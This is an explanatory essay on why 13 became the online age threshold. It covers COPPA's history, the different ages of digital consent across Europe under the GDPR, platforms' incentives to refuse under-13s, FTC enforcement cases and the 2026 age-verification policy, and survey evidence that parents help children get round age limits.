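Here, as in the discussion of the 1998 bills, a choice is arbitrary if the reasons available at the time supported other options equally well. Countries have a good reason to make everyone drive on the same side of the road, but that reason does not favour the left or the right, so the choice of side is arbitrary. Icenogle's and Orben's findings came two decades after COPPA, so they are relevant to whether to keep 13, but not to whether Congress chose it arbitrarily.

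The FTC had evidence that young children misjudge commercial motives, a survey of worried parents, and existing rules that separated children from teenagers at about thirteen, so the age was not entirely arbitrary.

The evidence allowed a range of ages, and nothing in the research made 13 a better choice than 12 or 14. The advertising research of the time gave a firm minimum of about 8. Its strictest measure suggested that many children still needed help after 12, but did not show when they stopped needing it. Conventions favoured 12 or 13.

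Thirteen is a reasonable age at which to let a children's website take an email address without asking a parent. It is harder to defend as the age of readiness for social media, although some people now treat it that way. Congress had no evidence about whether 13-year-olds were ready for social networks when it chose the number, and could hardly have had any, since Facebook did not exist until 2004.

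The strongest reason for an age near 13 is that regulators could apply it. If children and teenagers use different sites, a regulator can protect the children without sorting a mixed audience. The FTC did not give this as its reason for the age, but the magazine article that Pitofsky cited in 1998 describes this separation between the sites children and teenagers visited, which the 1978 television rule had lacked.

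In 2010, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Progress & Freedom Foundation and the Electronic Frontier Foundation called the age of thirteen "not arbitrary" and argued that a regulator can recognise a site for young children much more easily than one for older teenagers.

This is a good argument for putting the line somewhere between childhood and the middle teens, but it is too coarse to pick out 13. Within a single paragraph the three groups refer to sites for a "12-and-under" audience and then to sites for "those under 12", as if the two were the same, and for their argument they are. The magazine article has a similar gap, since its children's sites stop at 11 and its teenagers start at 13, which leaves the 12-year-olds on neither side. **Thirteen is therefore arbitrary as against 12 or 14, but not as against 8 or 17.**

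Even this defence works only where a site's content shows who it is for, as with a cartoon site in 1998. On a video service where 11-year-olds and 15-year-olds watch the same clips, the company can tell little about a viewer's age from the content, and has to find out some other way or not find out.

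## Europe's ages of digital consent, from 13 to 16

European governments had to choose an age of digital consent when the GDPR took effect in 2018. A child can now consent alone to the use of her data at 13 in Sweden, 14 in Austria, 15 in France and 16 in Germany. These governments faced the same question at about the same time, with twenty more years of experience than Congress had in 1998, so their choices help test how well founded 13 was.

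### How Article 8 came to allow four ages

The EU's previous data protection law, a 1995 directive, did not mention children. Mc Cullagh (2016), in *The general data protection regulation*, names Spain as the only country that used the directive to set an age of consent, though the Netherlands later said that its old law had used 16. Spain's age was 14, which Mc Cullagh notes is why the Spanish social network Tuenti admitted users from that age. Elsewhere companies set the age themselves, and 13 became the most common minimum because Facebook applied its American minimum.

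In January 2012 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to require a parent's authorisation for children under 13. The Commission wrote in its impact assessment that the rules on children's consent "take inspiration for the age limit" from the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, and it expected them to put no "undue and unrealistic burden" on companies. In the same chapter, it estimated that studying the risks of a data project would cost a company from €14,000 for a small study to €149,000 for a large one, but it discussed the age limit in only one sentence and did not consider an alternative.

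The Commission also took verifiable parental consent from COPPA, but not the actual-knowledge test. Legal scholars noticed the American influence. Macenaite and Kosta (2017) asked in the subtitle of *Consent for processing children's personal data in the EU* whether Europe was "following in US footsteps".

The 2012 draft also defined a child, for the whole regulation, as anyone under 18. Facebook and an American business lobby asked to lower the age in this definition to 13 too, arguing that this was closer to "the prevailing standard in Europe". The argument was circular, since 13 prevailed in Europe largely because of Facebook's own terms. By December 2015 the negotiators had dropped the definition.

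The consent age then changed twice in eleven days. On 4 December 2015 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, published a draft that raised it to 16. Neither Mc Cullagh nor ITPro's *EU says it won't raise social media age to 16*, a news report from that month, gives a reason for the increase. Technology companies and child-safety groups objected. The child-safety groups argued in an open letter that the change would deprive teenagers of "educational and social opportunities" and lead them to lie about their ages instead of asking their parents.

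On 15 December the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament agreed on the final text, which sets the age at 16 but lets each country choose a lower one, down to 13. The British MEP Timothy Kirkhope welcomed the news that "the UK's age of consent will not be forced to change". The UK had no age of digital consent in law. British children could join Facebook at 13 because Facebook's terms said so, which means Kirkhope was already treating a company's rule as a national one.

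Karolina Mojzesowicz, a Commission official, later explained the compromise at a Brussels meeting recorded in *The General Data Protection Regulation and children's rights* (2017). Parliament and the Council could not agree on one age, she said, because children's consent is closely linked to national civil law, which sets different ages in different countries. Mc Cullagh puts more weight on lobbying, and complains that neither the Commission nor the Council assessed the merits of 13, 16 or any age between. Both explanations can be true. Differences in national law explain why governments wanted a choice, but not why they could go no lower than 13, which the Commission had taken from COPPA.

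### What each country chose

When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, the age of digital consent was 16 in any country that had not yet legislated for a lower one. *The GDPR child's age of consent for data processing across the EU* (Milkaite and Lievens, 2019) tracked the national laws as they appeared. Denmark's more recent change comes from *Lovforslag nr. L 79* (Folketinget, 2023), a bill before the Danish parliament, and the ages for Greece and Slovenia come from a justice ministry answer to parliament on that bill.

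| Age | Set by early June 2018 | Set later |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Malta, Sweden, UK | Latvia (July 2018), Norway (2018), Belgium (September 2018), Finland (act passed November 2018), Estonia (January 2019), Portugal (2019) |
| 14 | Austria | Lithuania (July 2018), Cyprus (July 2018), Italy (September 2018), Spain (December 2018), Bulgaria (March 2019) |
| 15 | None | France (June 2018), Czechia (April 2019), Greece and Slovenia (both by late 2023), Denmark (January 2024, previously 13) |
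| 16 | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | None |

Of the EU's 27 members, seven set the age of digital consent at 13, six at 14, five at 15 and nine at 16. The UK has left the EU and Norway never joined, but both apply the same GDPR article.

Hungary, Luxembourg, Poland and Romania are among the nine countries at 16 because the laws they passed to carry out the GDPR do not mention children's consent, so the default applies. Poland's government had proposed 13 and given a reason, but the final law left the clause out without explanation. If the negotiators had made 13 the default in 2015 and allowed countries to raise it, some of these four would probably be at 13 today.

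In several countries, the proposed age changed before the law passed. Ireland's bill set it at 13 until opposition parties got it raised to 16 in the spring of 2018. Czechia's proposed age rose from 13 to 15, and Estonia's fell from 14 to 13. Spain's government proposed lowering the existing age of 14 to 13, but parliament kept it at 14.

### The reasons governments gave

**Some governments cited the minimum ages that companies already set.** The UK's explanatory notes justified 13 as "in line with the minimum age set as a matter of contract" by popular services, and gave Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram as examples. Portugal cited the terms of many international platforms and the choices of other EU countries. The head of Estonia's data protection authority argued that Google and Facebook already used 13, following US law, and that there was no reason to treat young Europeans differently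 from young Americans.

Facebook took its minimum age from COPPA, so European governments that copied Facebook's minimum were adopting the judgement Congress made in 1998, often without discussing whether it was sound. Their agreement on 13 is therefore much weaker support for that age than if each had arrived at it separately.

Belgium gave a related but better reason, based on how children behaved online. In February 2018 its secretary of state for privacy said that "digital is the new normal" and that 13 matched how children used the internet. The Belgian privacy authority agreed, describing social media as part of children's social development, and asked for more teaching about the risks of sharing information. But common use doesn't show whether a 13-year-old understands what she is agreeing to, and many 11-year-olds were using social networks too.

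**Others looked to their own civil law**, as Mojzesowicz's account would predict. Slovenia's draft mentioned COPPA but chose 15, the age at which its family code lets a child take legal action alone. The Netherlands kept 16 because its previous data law had used it. Poland based its proposal, later abandoned, on its civil code, which lets people make small everyday contracts from 13. The French data protection authority found no decisive reason to depart from 16, a common threshold in contract and banking matters, but parliament then chose 15. Both the child and a parent must consent when the child is under 15.

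This approach at least makes the new rule consistent with a country's other rules about children. But age thresholds for buying a sandwich or opening a bank account were not designed for decisions about data, where the harm from a bad choice is harder for a child to see.

Governments also weighed protection against access. Denmark originally chose 13 because of the educational and social benefits of online services. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reported that the children's rights organisations it heard all supported 13. The opposition parties that won the vote for 16 wanted to protect teenagers from profiling and targeted advertising, and cited Germany and the Netherlands. Google lobbied Croatia for 13, citing COPPA and the Commission's 2012 draft, and argued that some teenagers need privacy from their parents. The American Chamber of Commerce in Croatia asked for 15, but Croatia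 chose 16.

None of the reasons that Milkaite and Lievens report is based on measurements of what children understand at different ages. Norway came closest, with a long discussion of children's maturity and of the opinions of the bodies it consulted. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's use of the internet, told the Brussels meeting that there was very little evidence on when children can give informed consent. Most research on consent concerned medical treatment and taking part in studies.

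Livingstone also cited research by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which found that a 15-year-old in a poor home knew about as much as an 11-year-old in a rich one. If that is right, family background makes a four-year difference within one country, which is more than the three-year range the GDPR allows.

Strong evidence for a particular age would probably have produced more agreement. Mc Cullagh sees no obvious reason why children should mature faster in one country than in another, and attributes the range of ages to different historical and cultural attitudes to maturity. But governments that agree on what a 14-year-old understands can still disagree about how far to trust parents, or how much to value a teenager's privacy from them. The disagreement shows that the evidence did not settle the age, but it doesn't show that any particular government chose badly.

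No country could go below 13, so the seven at that age may include some that would have preferred 12. Twelve was a plausible choice, since the UK's 2018 act presumes that a child of that age in Scotland is mature enough to exercise her data rights, unless someone shows otherwise.

### Consent ages and account ages

Denmark's 2024 change did not require 13- and 14-year-olds to get their parents' agreement before using social media, because Article 8 covers consent to the use of data and sets no age for having an account.

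In April 2024 the newspaper Politiken reported that Snapchat and TikTok were refusing to follow the new Danish rules. Folketinget's *Udkast til tale*, a draft of the minister's reply to members of parliament, shows that they had asked whether the age had not been raised to protect children on social media in particular. IAPP's *Denmark's DPA responds to children's data processing concerns* reports that the data protection authority believes the consent age does not necessarily affect children's access to these services.

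According to an official Danish answer on eu.dk, platforms treat opening an account as a contract with the child, so their minimum age can be lower than the age of digital consent, as long as the child can validly make the contract. Certain kinds of personalised advertising probably do require consent, however, because of a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice and later decisions by the European Data Protection Board. A 14-year-old in Copenhagen can therefore open an account on the platform's terms, but the platform would probably need her parent's agreement before using her data for those advertisements.

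Platforms can lawfully use minors' data on the basis of a contract only if the minors can make contracts under national law. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 policy paper from interface, found that platforms relied on this basis without checking whether they could.

The GDPR also does not specify which country's age applies when a service is based in one country and the child lives in another. Mojzesowicz said in 2017 that Germany and the Netherlands preferred the age of the country where the company was established. That would have made Ireland's choice of 16 very important, because many global platforms have their main EU office there. Other governments wanted the age of the country where the child lives. The Norwegian government takes this approach in its proposal to raise Norway's age from 13 to 15, which would apply to children living in Norway wherever the company is established.

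Van der Hof and Ouburg (2021), in *Methods for Obtaining Parental Consent and Maintaining Children Rights*, examined apps and games that children use and found that most just asked users their age. Some automatically applied the consent age of the country where the researchers signed up. Services that asked for a parent typically requested an email address, which a child could supply herself, and only one checked that the person who answered was the parent.

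### WhatsApp's two changes of age

WhatsApp reacted more strongly than most. On 24 April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, it announced that it would raise its minimum age from 13 to 16 in Europe but keep it at 13 elsewhere, according to the German broadcaster DW. It would ask users to confirm that they were at least 16, though DW noted that it was unclear how WhatsApp could check, since it holds little information about its users.

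Sixteen was the only age that would satisfy Article 8 in every country without involving a parent, and many countries had not yet passed their laws. This would explain why WhatsApp applied 16 even where the national age was going to be lower, though the company did not give it as a reason. The UK's explanatory notes were out of date when the act became law on 23 May, because they named WhatsApp as a service whose minimum age supported the choice of 13, and WhatsApp had just announced 16 for the UK.

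Facebook owned WhatsApp and was also subject to Article 8, but it kept its own minimum age at 13. klicksafe's *WhatsApp raises the minimum age for use to 16 years old* (2018), an article from a German internet safety service, describes Facebook's plan for a tool through which parents could give permission for users aged 13 to 15. A 14-year-old in Germany could therefore use Facebook, though she needed her parents' agreement for some uses of her data, but WhatsApp's terms excluded her even if her parents approved.

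WhatsApp kept its minimum age of 16 in Europe and the UK for almost six years. In February 2024 it announced a return to 13, which took effect in April. Its stated reason, reported in Brennan and Cooban's CNN article *WhatsApp lowers minimum age in Europe to 13*, was to have "a consistent minimum age requirement for WhatsApp globally". The British campaign group Smartphone Free Childhood accused the company of putting profits before children's safety, and Vicky Ford, a Conservative member of the UK parliament, called it "irresponsible" to make the change without first consulting parents.

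No change in the law explains the return to 13. Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands still had a consent age of 16, and Denmark had raised its own to 15 three months earlier. In 2023, however, after regulators gave WhatsApp six months to make its data use comply with the GDPR, it moved some processing, such as developing new features, to the ground of "legitimate interests", according to *WhatsApp moves to legitimate interests as its legal basis* (2023), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin. A company using that ground has to weigh its interests against the user's, especially a child's, but does not need a parent's consent. The move may have made 13 easier to defend, but the note does not connect it with the age limit, and WhatsApp's own explanation for the return to 13 was uniformity.

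The two changes suggest that global companies are drawn to 13 regardless of European law. WhatsApp could have kept 16, and in countries such as the UK it could have used 13 all along. When it adopted a single minimum age worldwide, it chose 13, the American one.

This also limits what anyone can learn about consent ages by comparing how children fare across Europe. Belgium's consent age is three years lower than Germany's, but a 14-year-old in either country can usually open the same accounts by typing in the same date of birth, and the two countries also differ in their schools, incomes and family habits. Comparing Danish children before and after Denmark changed its age would avoid the differences between countries, but the Danish bill exempted consents that children had given before 2024, and Snapchat and TikTok went on admitting 13-year-olds.

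## How a parental-consent rule became a sign-up rule

When WhatsApp adopted 13 as its minimum age worldwide, no law required it to refuse younger children. COPPA allows an 11-year-old to join any service that will accept her, provided a parent consents. Most general-audience services do not give parents that choice, because asking for consent costs money and brings legal duties, while refusing children costs almost nothing.

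### Why refusing is cheaper than asking

COPPA's duties cover most of what people do on a modern service. The FTC counts a service as collecting personal information if it lets a child make that information public, so a comment box or chat function is enough. In 2007 the agency advised that a child needed a parent's consent even to send an electronic greeting card with a message she had typed. In 2013 it expanded its definition of personal information to include identifiers that recognise a device across websites, which advertisers use to target people by their interests. After that, a company needed a parent's consent to show such advertising to a user it knew was a child.

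Getting a parent's agreement costs money. The advocacy groups CDT, PFF and EFF, which called the age of 13 "not arbitrary" in 2010, listed some of the expenses in the same comments: staff to supervise chat rooms, answer parents and process permission forms. They did not estimate the amounts.

Under the actual-knowledge test, a general-audience operator can avoid these requirements by asking for a birth date at sign-up and refusing anyone whose answer puts them under 13. Its records then contain only users who claim to be 13 or older, including any 11-year-old who entered a false date.

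Checking users' ages more closely can only add to the company's duties. If it studied a user's photographs and concluded that she was 11, it would have to ask a parent for consent or delete her data. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the company to ask for an age once, act on any clear report that a user is a child, and go no further. Facebook and MySpace worked this way in 2010. Their terms barred under-13s, and they took down a child's profile if someone reported it.

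A service made mainly for children cannot do this, so it has to ask parents or collect almost nothing.

### An invented example

A small calculation makes the incentive easier to see. **All the figures in it are invented.**

Suppose a social app earns $20 a year from an average user through targeted advertising, but only $5 from a user who can be shown only contextual advertising, which is matched to the page instead of the person. A 12-year-old is on average six months from her 13th birthday, so six months of revenue is at stake. Each request for consent costs the company $1, and one parent in four completes the process, so each child it admits costs $4. Dealing with parents afterwards costs $1 a year, or 50 cents for the six months.

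| What happens to the 12-year-old | Revenue | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent consents, and she sees contextual advertising | $2.50 | $4.50 | −$2.00 |
| A parent consents to targeted advertising as well | $10.00 | $4.50 | +$5.50 |
| The company refuses her and she stays away | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The company refuses her and she returns with a false birth date | $10.00 | $0 | +$10.00 |

The figure of a quarter has some basis. *Protecting Children Online*, a policy brief from the free-market Mercatus Center, quotes a petition estimating that creators earn 10 to 40% as much from contextual advertising as from targeted advertising. The petitioners were asking the FTC to reconsider its 2019 settlement with YouTube, so they had a reason to choose low figures.

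The order of the results matters more than the amounts. A child who gives a false birth date is the most profitable whenever obtaining parental consent costs anything and advertising to a known child earns no more than advertising to a supposed adult. A company can profit from her without wanting to, just by not checking her date of birth.

Asking parents for consent looks more profitable for younger children. An 8-year-old has up to five years before she turns 13. Over that time, contextual advertising would bring in $25 and the company would spend $9, a gain of $16. So the cost of consent per child does not explain why general-audience services refuse 8-year-olds too. Fixed costs explain more, since the company would need a version of its product without tracking, and staff to run it. If that cost $2 million a year, the company would need 625,000 such children to break even. A large platform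 might find that many, but some of them would otherwise have joined with a false birth date and earned it $20 a year each.

### What companies did after 2000

The earliest evidence concerns children's sites, which could not turn children away. The COPPA Rule took effect in April 2000, and that September ZDNet reported that a children's site had closed its chat because of the cost of complying. In 2001 Representative Billy Tauzin told a House hearing that the expense had forced companies to discontinue several products for children.

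The internet crash also began in 2000, so it is hard to know how many of these closures the Rule caused. The FTC's *Implementing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act* (2007), a review Congress had ordered in 1998, found no sign that the law had reduced the number of children's websites and stressed how many remained. Three years later, CDT, PFF and EFF concluded that small and family-owned businesses had largely disappeared from the market, partly because of COPPA. Both documents relied on the lawyer Parry Aftab, who had told the FTC that some small sites closed in the crash and that the Rule may have contributed.

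The FTC also reported that members of the industry did not find the costs overly burdensome. But the companies that wrote in included Nickelodeon and Time Warner, which could afford lawyers, and a family business that had closed in 2000 had little reason to comment in 2005. The agency had better evidence of how the remaining companies adapted. They designed games and activities that needed no personal information, or took only an email address under the exceptions that the Senate had added in October 1998. FTC staff looked at the most popular children's sites and found that many did the same.

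In their 2010 comments, CDT, PFF and EFF also described a tendency toward industry "lock-in". Companies that already had consent procedures dominated the market for children's services, and newcomers had to pay for such procedures before they could compete. The term referred to the position of established firms, not to the age of 13. The cost of complying could still make the age harder to change, because firms that have paid for a system built around 13 gain from keeping out rivals that have not.

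CDT, PFF and EFF went much further on general-audience services, claiming that nearly all website operators kept under-13s out to avoid the expense of complying. Their evidence was the terms of MySpace, Facebook and Second Life, a virtual world that barred everyone under 18. Three large services are too few to show what nearly all operators did, but Facebook was already becoming the model for others, and later terms fit the claim. Facebook, Messenger and TikTok all bar under-13s, as Mercatus Center notes, and AI companies wrote the same age into their terms.

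The 2007 and 2010 findings are compatible. Congress had asked the FTC about children's sites and children's access to information, and a child could read a great deal online without an account. The ban affected access to general services where people register, talk and post, which became far more important after 2007.

### Do children's services ask parents?

A service for children can break the law by collecting data without asking anyone. *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (Reyes, Wijesekera et al., 2018) tested how often this happened among 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps for Android. The researchers ran each app and recorded the data it sent out. A program pressed the buttons at random, so no parent could have consented.

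Most of the apps potentially violated COPPA, mainly because they used ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies. About 19% sent identifiers or other personal data through code whose terms prohibited its use in children's apps. Android lets users reset their advertising number, but 66% of the 3,454 apps that shared it also sent a permanent identifier, so resetting the number would not have stopped the tracking.

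The word "potentially" matters because COPPA lets operators use an identifier without consent to keep a service running, and a recording of outgoing data cannot show what the recipient did with it. Even so, the results suggest that many small developers did not control, or perhaps understand, the code in their own apps. It is unlikely that they all chose to take a legal risk.

*DiffAudit* (Figueira et al., 2024) compared the data that popular general-audience services sent for users registered as children, adolescents and adults. It found that services sent data before the user had given an age or any consent, and that they treated the age groups too much alike. The second finding reflects worse on the current system than the findings on apps, because these services had been told the child's age.

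### The FTC's cases

The FTC brought twelve COPPA cases between April 2000 and February 2007, eleven of them for civil penalties. It knew of no cases brought by states, though the Act lets them sue. An operator breaking the law in those years was unlikely to face a penalty. The agency promised "increasingly larger civil penalties" in its 2007 report, and they did grow. The table gives the main later cases apart from YouTube's.

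| Company | Allegation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Musical.ly, 2019 | Knew young children used its video app and collected their data without asking parents | $5.7 million |
| Epic Games, 2022 | Collected data from children playing Fortnite without asking parents | $275 million |
| Disney, 2025 | Failed to label children's videos on YouTube as made for children | $10 million |
| Apitor, 2025 | Let another company collect children's locations through the app for its toys | $500,000, suspended |
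| Iconic Hearts, 2025 | Collected data from children on Sendit, an anonymous messaging app | Lawsuit filed |
| TikTok, 2026 | Knowingly let children open accounts | $400 million agreed, in dispute |

The Disney and Apitor cases involved material made for children, so the government did not have to prove that anyone knew a particular user's age. According to the FTC, YouTube told Disney in 2020 that it was changing the labels on more than 300 Disney videos, but Disney kept labelling by channel instead of by video. Apitor will pay nothing if it told the truth about its finances, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *It's All About the Kids*.

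Sendit illustrates the actual-knowledge test. More than 116,000 users had reported being under 13, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and the FTC treats those reports as evidence that Iconic Hearts knew it had users under that age. The company asked users for their ages and, on the FTC's account, ignored the answers. If it had refused everyone who gave a low age, or had never asked, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. In *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks*, the lawyers Brandenburg and Vandris (2026) advise other companies to work out whether they already have actual knowledge of younger users.

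The longest-running case is TikTok's. Its parent company, ByteDance, bought Musical.ly and turned it into TikTok, which inherited an order from the 2019 settlement. According to *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026), the order required the company to take down every video made by a user under 13, and either to destroy the data it had wrongly collected or to get parents' consent for it. In 2024 the Justice Department sued, claiming that TikTok had knowingly continued to let children open accounts.

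TikTok and ByteDance agreed to settle in August 2026. They would pay $300 million at once and another $100 million if a court ended the 2019 order, whose reporting duties run until 2029 (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). On 21 September, Judge George Wu refused to end the order. News reports differ on what this did to the rest of the deal. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that he had rejected the whole settlement, while Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reported only that he would not end the order.

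A penalty of this size could easily exceed what a company earns from children. But the government is seeking it by alleging that TikTok knew some of its users were children, the same allegation that Musical.ly and Iconic Hearts faced. These cases make it dangerous for a company to learn that users are children and do nothing, but they change little for a company that never learned.

### Arguments for and against the practice

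Defenders of the system value its clarity. An operator of a general-audience service knows when its duties begin, because a child or a parent has told it something definite. CDT, PFF and EFF argued that if the law also counted what operators should have worked out, operators would protect themselves by collecting more information about every user, and a privacy law would reduce privacy.

Adults also have an interest in the birth-date question being easy to answer, because a site that must reliably separate children from adults has to check the adults too. This was a problem for another 1998 law, the Child Online Protection Act, which restricted material "harmful to minors" and has often been confused with COPPA. Federal courts blocked it, partly because age checks would have made adults give up their anonymity to read things they had a right to read. This argument weakened in 2025, when the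 Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, but that ruling does not settle whether a state can require them for services that children may lawfully use.

Critics can point out that Senator Bryan's summary listed parents' involvement in their children's online activities first among the law's goals, yet the sign-up rule leaves them out. A mother who has looked at an app and thinks it suits her 12-year-old daughter has no way to give the company her consent. If they are honest about the girl's age, the company refuses her. If the girl claims to be older, as many children do, she gets an account, but her mother has no parental rights over it and the company may treat the girl as an adult.

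Both sides have a good point. Anonymity and clear duties are reasons to keep the actual-knowledge test, but not to refuse a child who gives her true age and whose parents agree. A service could keep its simple birth-date question, leave adults alone, and offer parental consent to the children who answer honestly. It would have to collect some data about those parents, such as a card number, which refusing the children avoids. That is a real advantage of the ban, but a small one compared with the loss of the parents' choice, and the cost of obtaining consent is still the better explanation for the ban.

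### Age checks and the FTC's 2026 policy statement

The FTC wrote in 2007 that the growth of general-audience sites attractive to children called for extra measures such as age verification. For years afterwards its Rule discouraged such measures, because a company needed a parent's consent to scan an 11-year-old's face but could not know the child's age until it had done the scan. Agency leaders acknowledged the problem at a workshop in January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026).

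On 25 February 2026 the commissioners voted 2–0 to stop enforcing this part of the Rule. Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology*, the agency will not act against a general-audience or mixed-audience operator that collects personal information without a parent's consent only to determine a user's age. The statement covers documents, estimates from a face, and guesses from behaviour. In return the operator must:

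- use the information for nothing else and delete it promptly;
- keep it secure, and share it only with companies that promise in writing to do the same;
- describe the check in its privacy policy;
- take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate;
- follow the rest of the COPPA Rule.

The protection is limited because states can still sue under COPPA and future commissioners can withdraw the statement. Cooley also notes that the statement gives no new protection to an operator that keeps the information to stop a child from getting round the check later. A company that deletes a face scan, as the FTC asks, may struggle to recognise the same child when she tries again the next day.

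The statement removes one good reason not to check ages, which was that the check itself could break the law. A check that finds a child still triggers COPPA's duties. In a footnote, the FTC gives the example of a tool that identifies a user as 11, which gives the operator the actual knowledge that makes those duties apply. In the invented example above, catching a 12-year-old who gave a false birth date turns the company's $10 gain into nothing if it refuses her, or into a $2 loss if it asks her parents and shows her contextual advertising. The company also has to pay for the check.

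Julie Dawson, a policy officer at Yoti, which sells age checks, wrote that 2026 could be the year "the 'actual knowledge' paradox begins to unwind" if the FTC writes its position on age checks into the Rule, which it plans to review, according to IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*. But an exception for age checks, even a permanent one, would only remove the legal risk of finding out a user's age. Congress would have to change the knowledge test in the Act, as the COPPA 2.0 bill would, to make it legally risky for services not to find out.

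The statement should therefore help mainly companies that already have a reason to check. Some states require age checks for social media, as do bans in other countries. A company in litigation may want to show that it looks for children, as TikTok did when it told Judge Wu's court about systems that identify under-13s who misstate their age. The FTC has removed a legal risk for these companies. A general-audience service under no such pressure can still ask for a birth date, accept the answer and comply with COPPA.

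## What children and parents report

Most services accept whatever birth date a new user enters, so families largely decide for themselves whether to follow the age limit, and many choose not to. Yet most parents, including most of those whose own children joined too young, tell researchers they want social networks to have a minimum age.

### American parents and Facebook in 2011

The most detailed study is *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), in which danah boyd, Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents who had a child aged 10 to 14 at home. The lead researcher, boyd, worked at Microsoft, which supported the study.

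The polling company Harris Interactive ran the survey online in July 2011, using a panel of people who had agreed to answer surveys for a chance at a reward. The researchers weighted the answers to match American parents as a whole and left out anyone who worked in the software industry. Each parent answered about their child closest in age to 12. Facebook's terms required users to be at least 13.

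| Child's age | Had a Facebook account | Parent knew at sign-up | Parents who knew and helped create the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 95% | 78% |
| 11 | 32% | 88% | 68% |
| 12 | 55% | 82% | 76% |
| 13 | 69% | 82% | 60% |
| 14 | 78% | 88% | 47% |

The last two columns cover only children with accounts. For 10-year-olds, that is about 30 families, so those two figures are rough. Figures for the larger groups are more reliable. Of all the parents, 36% said their child had joined before turning 13. Among parents who knew their child had signed up early, 68% had helped.

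Of the parents who had helped an underage child, 90% said that Facebook had a minimum age, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why they helped. Among all parents, only 53% thought there was a minimum, and fewer than half of those named 13, so about a quarter of all parents knew the actual rule. The most common wrong answers were 18 and 16. Of the parents who thought there was a minimum, 35% thought it was a recommendation.

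In an open-ended question, the researchers then asked the parents who believed in a minimum why Facebook had one. The most common answer was that they did not know. Others mentioned adult content, bullying or strangers, and one wrote "to protect minors from perverts". A few gave legal reasons, often along with concerns about sexual predators. Two of the more than 500 parents mentioned privacy, which the law behind the rule is meant to protect.

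The survey probably did not miss many accounts that children kept secret from their parents. A Pew Research Center survey of children at about the same time found 45% of online 12-year-olds on a social network, below the 55% whose parents reported a Facebook account. Some parents may have been reluctant to admit helping a child lie, in which case the true share was higher.

The researchers also found that 78% of parents would let a child join some online service below its minimum age, but this result depends heavily on how they asked. Parents could choose from a list of acceptable circumstances, such as schoolwork (54%) or keeping in touch with family (48%), but had only one option for refusing. The question also covered every kind of service, so a parent who approved of an email account for writing to a grandmother counted in the 78%.

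boyd and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should give up age-based rules and protect the privacy of users of all ages. Their survey is good evidence against the sign-up ban, which led parents to help children lie and so to lose the rights COPPA gives them. It is weaker evidence against age limits as such. When the researchers made parents choose, 57% preferred restrictions on collecting children's data even if social networks then banned children, and 43% wanted parents to decide.

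### A privacy rule that people read as a safety rating

The survey followed five years of interviews with parents, teachers and young people in 17 states. *How the COPPA, as Implemented, Is Misinterpreted by the Public* (boyd, Gasser and Palfrey, 2010), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, reported that families at every level of income and education thought the limit meant a site was unsuitable for children under 13. Only those already involved in debates about privacy knew otherwise. Sites did not explain the rule at sign-up, so people had little chance to learn its purpose.

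Parents tended to accept the limit on social networks, which they thought younger children could not handle, but they objected to it on email, instant messaging and video calls. Some had opened accounts for children of 6 or 8, usually so the child could talk to grandparents, and supervised these accounts closely. One parent said of the websites, "Who are they to tell me how to be a good parent?" When boyd asked young people who had taught them to lie about their age, most said their parents.

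The statement gives no counts and was written to persuade Congress to change the law. But the survey a year later, which used a different method, found the same misunderstanding in a national sample. In a later comment to the FTC, boyd (2011) wrote that even parents who had formally consented under COPPA had little idea why a site needed their consent or what they were permitting.

The American film industry's PG-13 rating may have encouraged the mistake, because it uses the same age to warn parents about content. Jargon suggested that parents might think of the online limit in the same way. In pilot interviews for the 2011 survey, many parents made the opposite mistake about film ratings, thinking they were legal requirements when the industry runs them voluntarily.

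Parents who see the age limit as something like a film rating can support it and still help their own child get round it. A rating gives general advice about an average child, and parents expect to make exceptions for their own. Seeing the limit this way also makes a 13th birthday look like evidence that a child is ready.

### British children under 13

The UK regulator Ofcom surveys children every year. Its *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) found that 90% of children aged 8 to 12 had recently used at least one service that requires users to be 13 to open their own account. The figure was 76% among 8-year-olds. YouTube was the most common (63%), followed by WhatsApp (52%) and TikTok (45%).

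These figures from late 2025 measure use, and a child can use a service without breaking its rules. For example, an 8-year-old may watch YouTube through a supervised account that a parent has approved, and Ofcom could not separate these children from the rest. Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) came closer to measuring rule-breaking. It reported that 60% of the 8- to 12-year-olds who used large platforms had their own profile. Up to two-thirds of these children had help from a parent or guardian in setting up at least one profile, similar to the American result of 2011.

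Children may misremember which apps they used in the past month, but Ofcom also recorded what 701 children aged 8 to 14 did on their phones, tablets and computers for four weeks. Those aged 10 to 12 spent an average of 34 minutes a day on Snapchat and 16 on TikTok, counting children who never opened the apps. Both services set their minimum age at 13, so the recordings confirm the survey finding that underage use is common.

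Only 5% of children told Ofcom that they had circumvented an age check. Yet in August 2024, 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a profile had a recorded age of 18 or over, according to Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves*. Some of them had probably forgotten entering a false date, had left it to a parent, or did not think of it as circumvention. Asking children whether they have broken the rule will therefore reveal much less rule-breaking than comparing their real and recorded ages.

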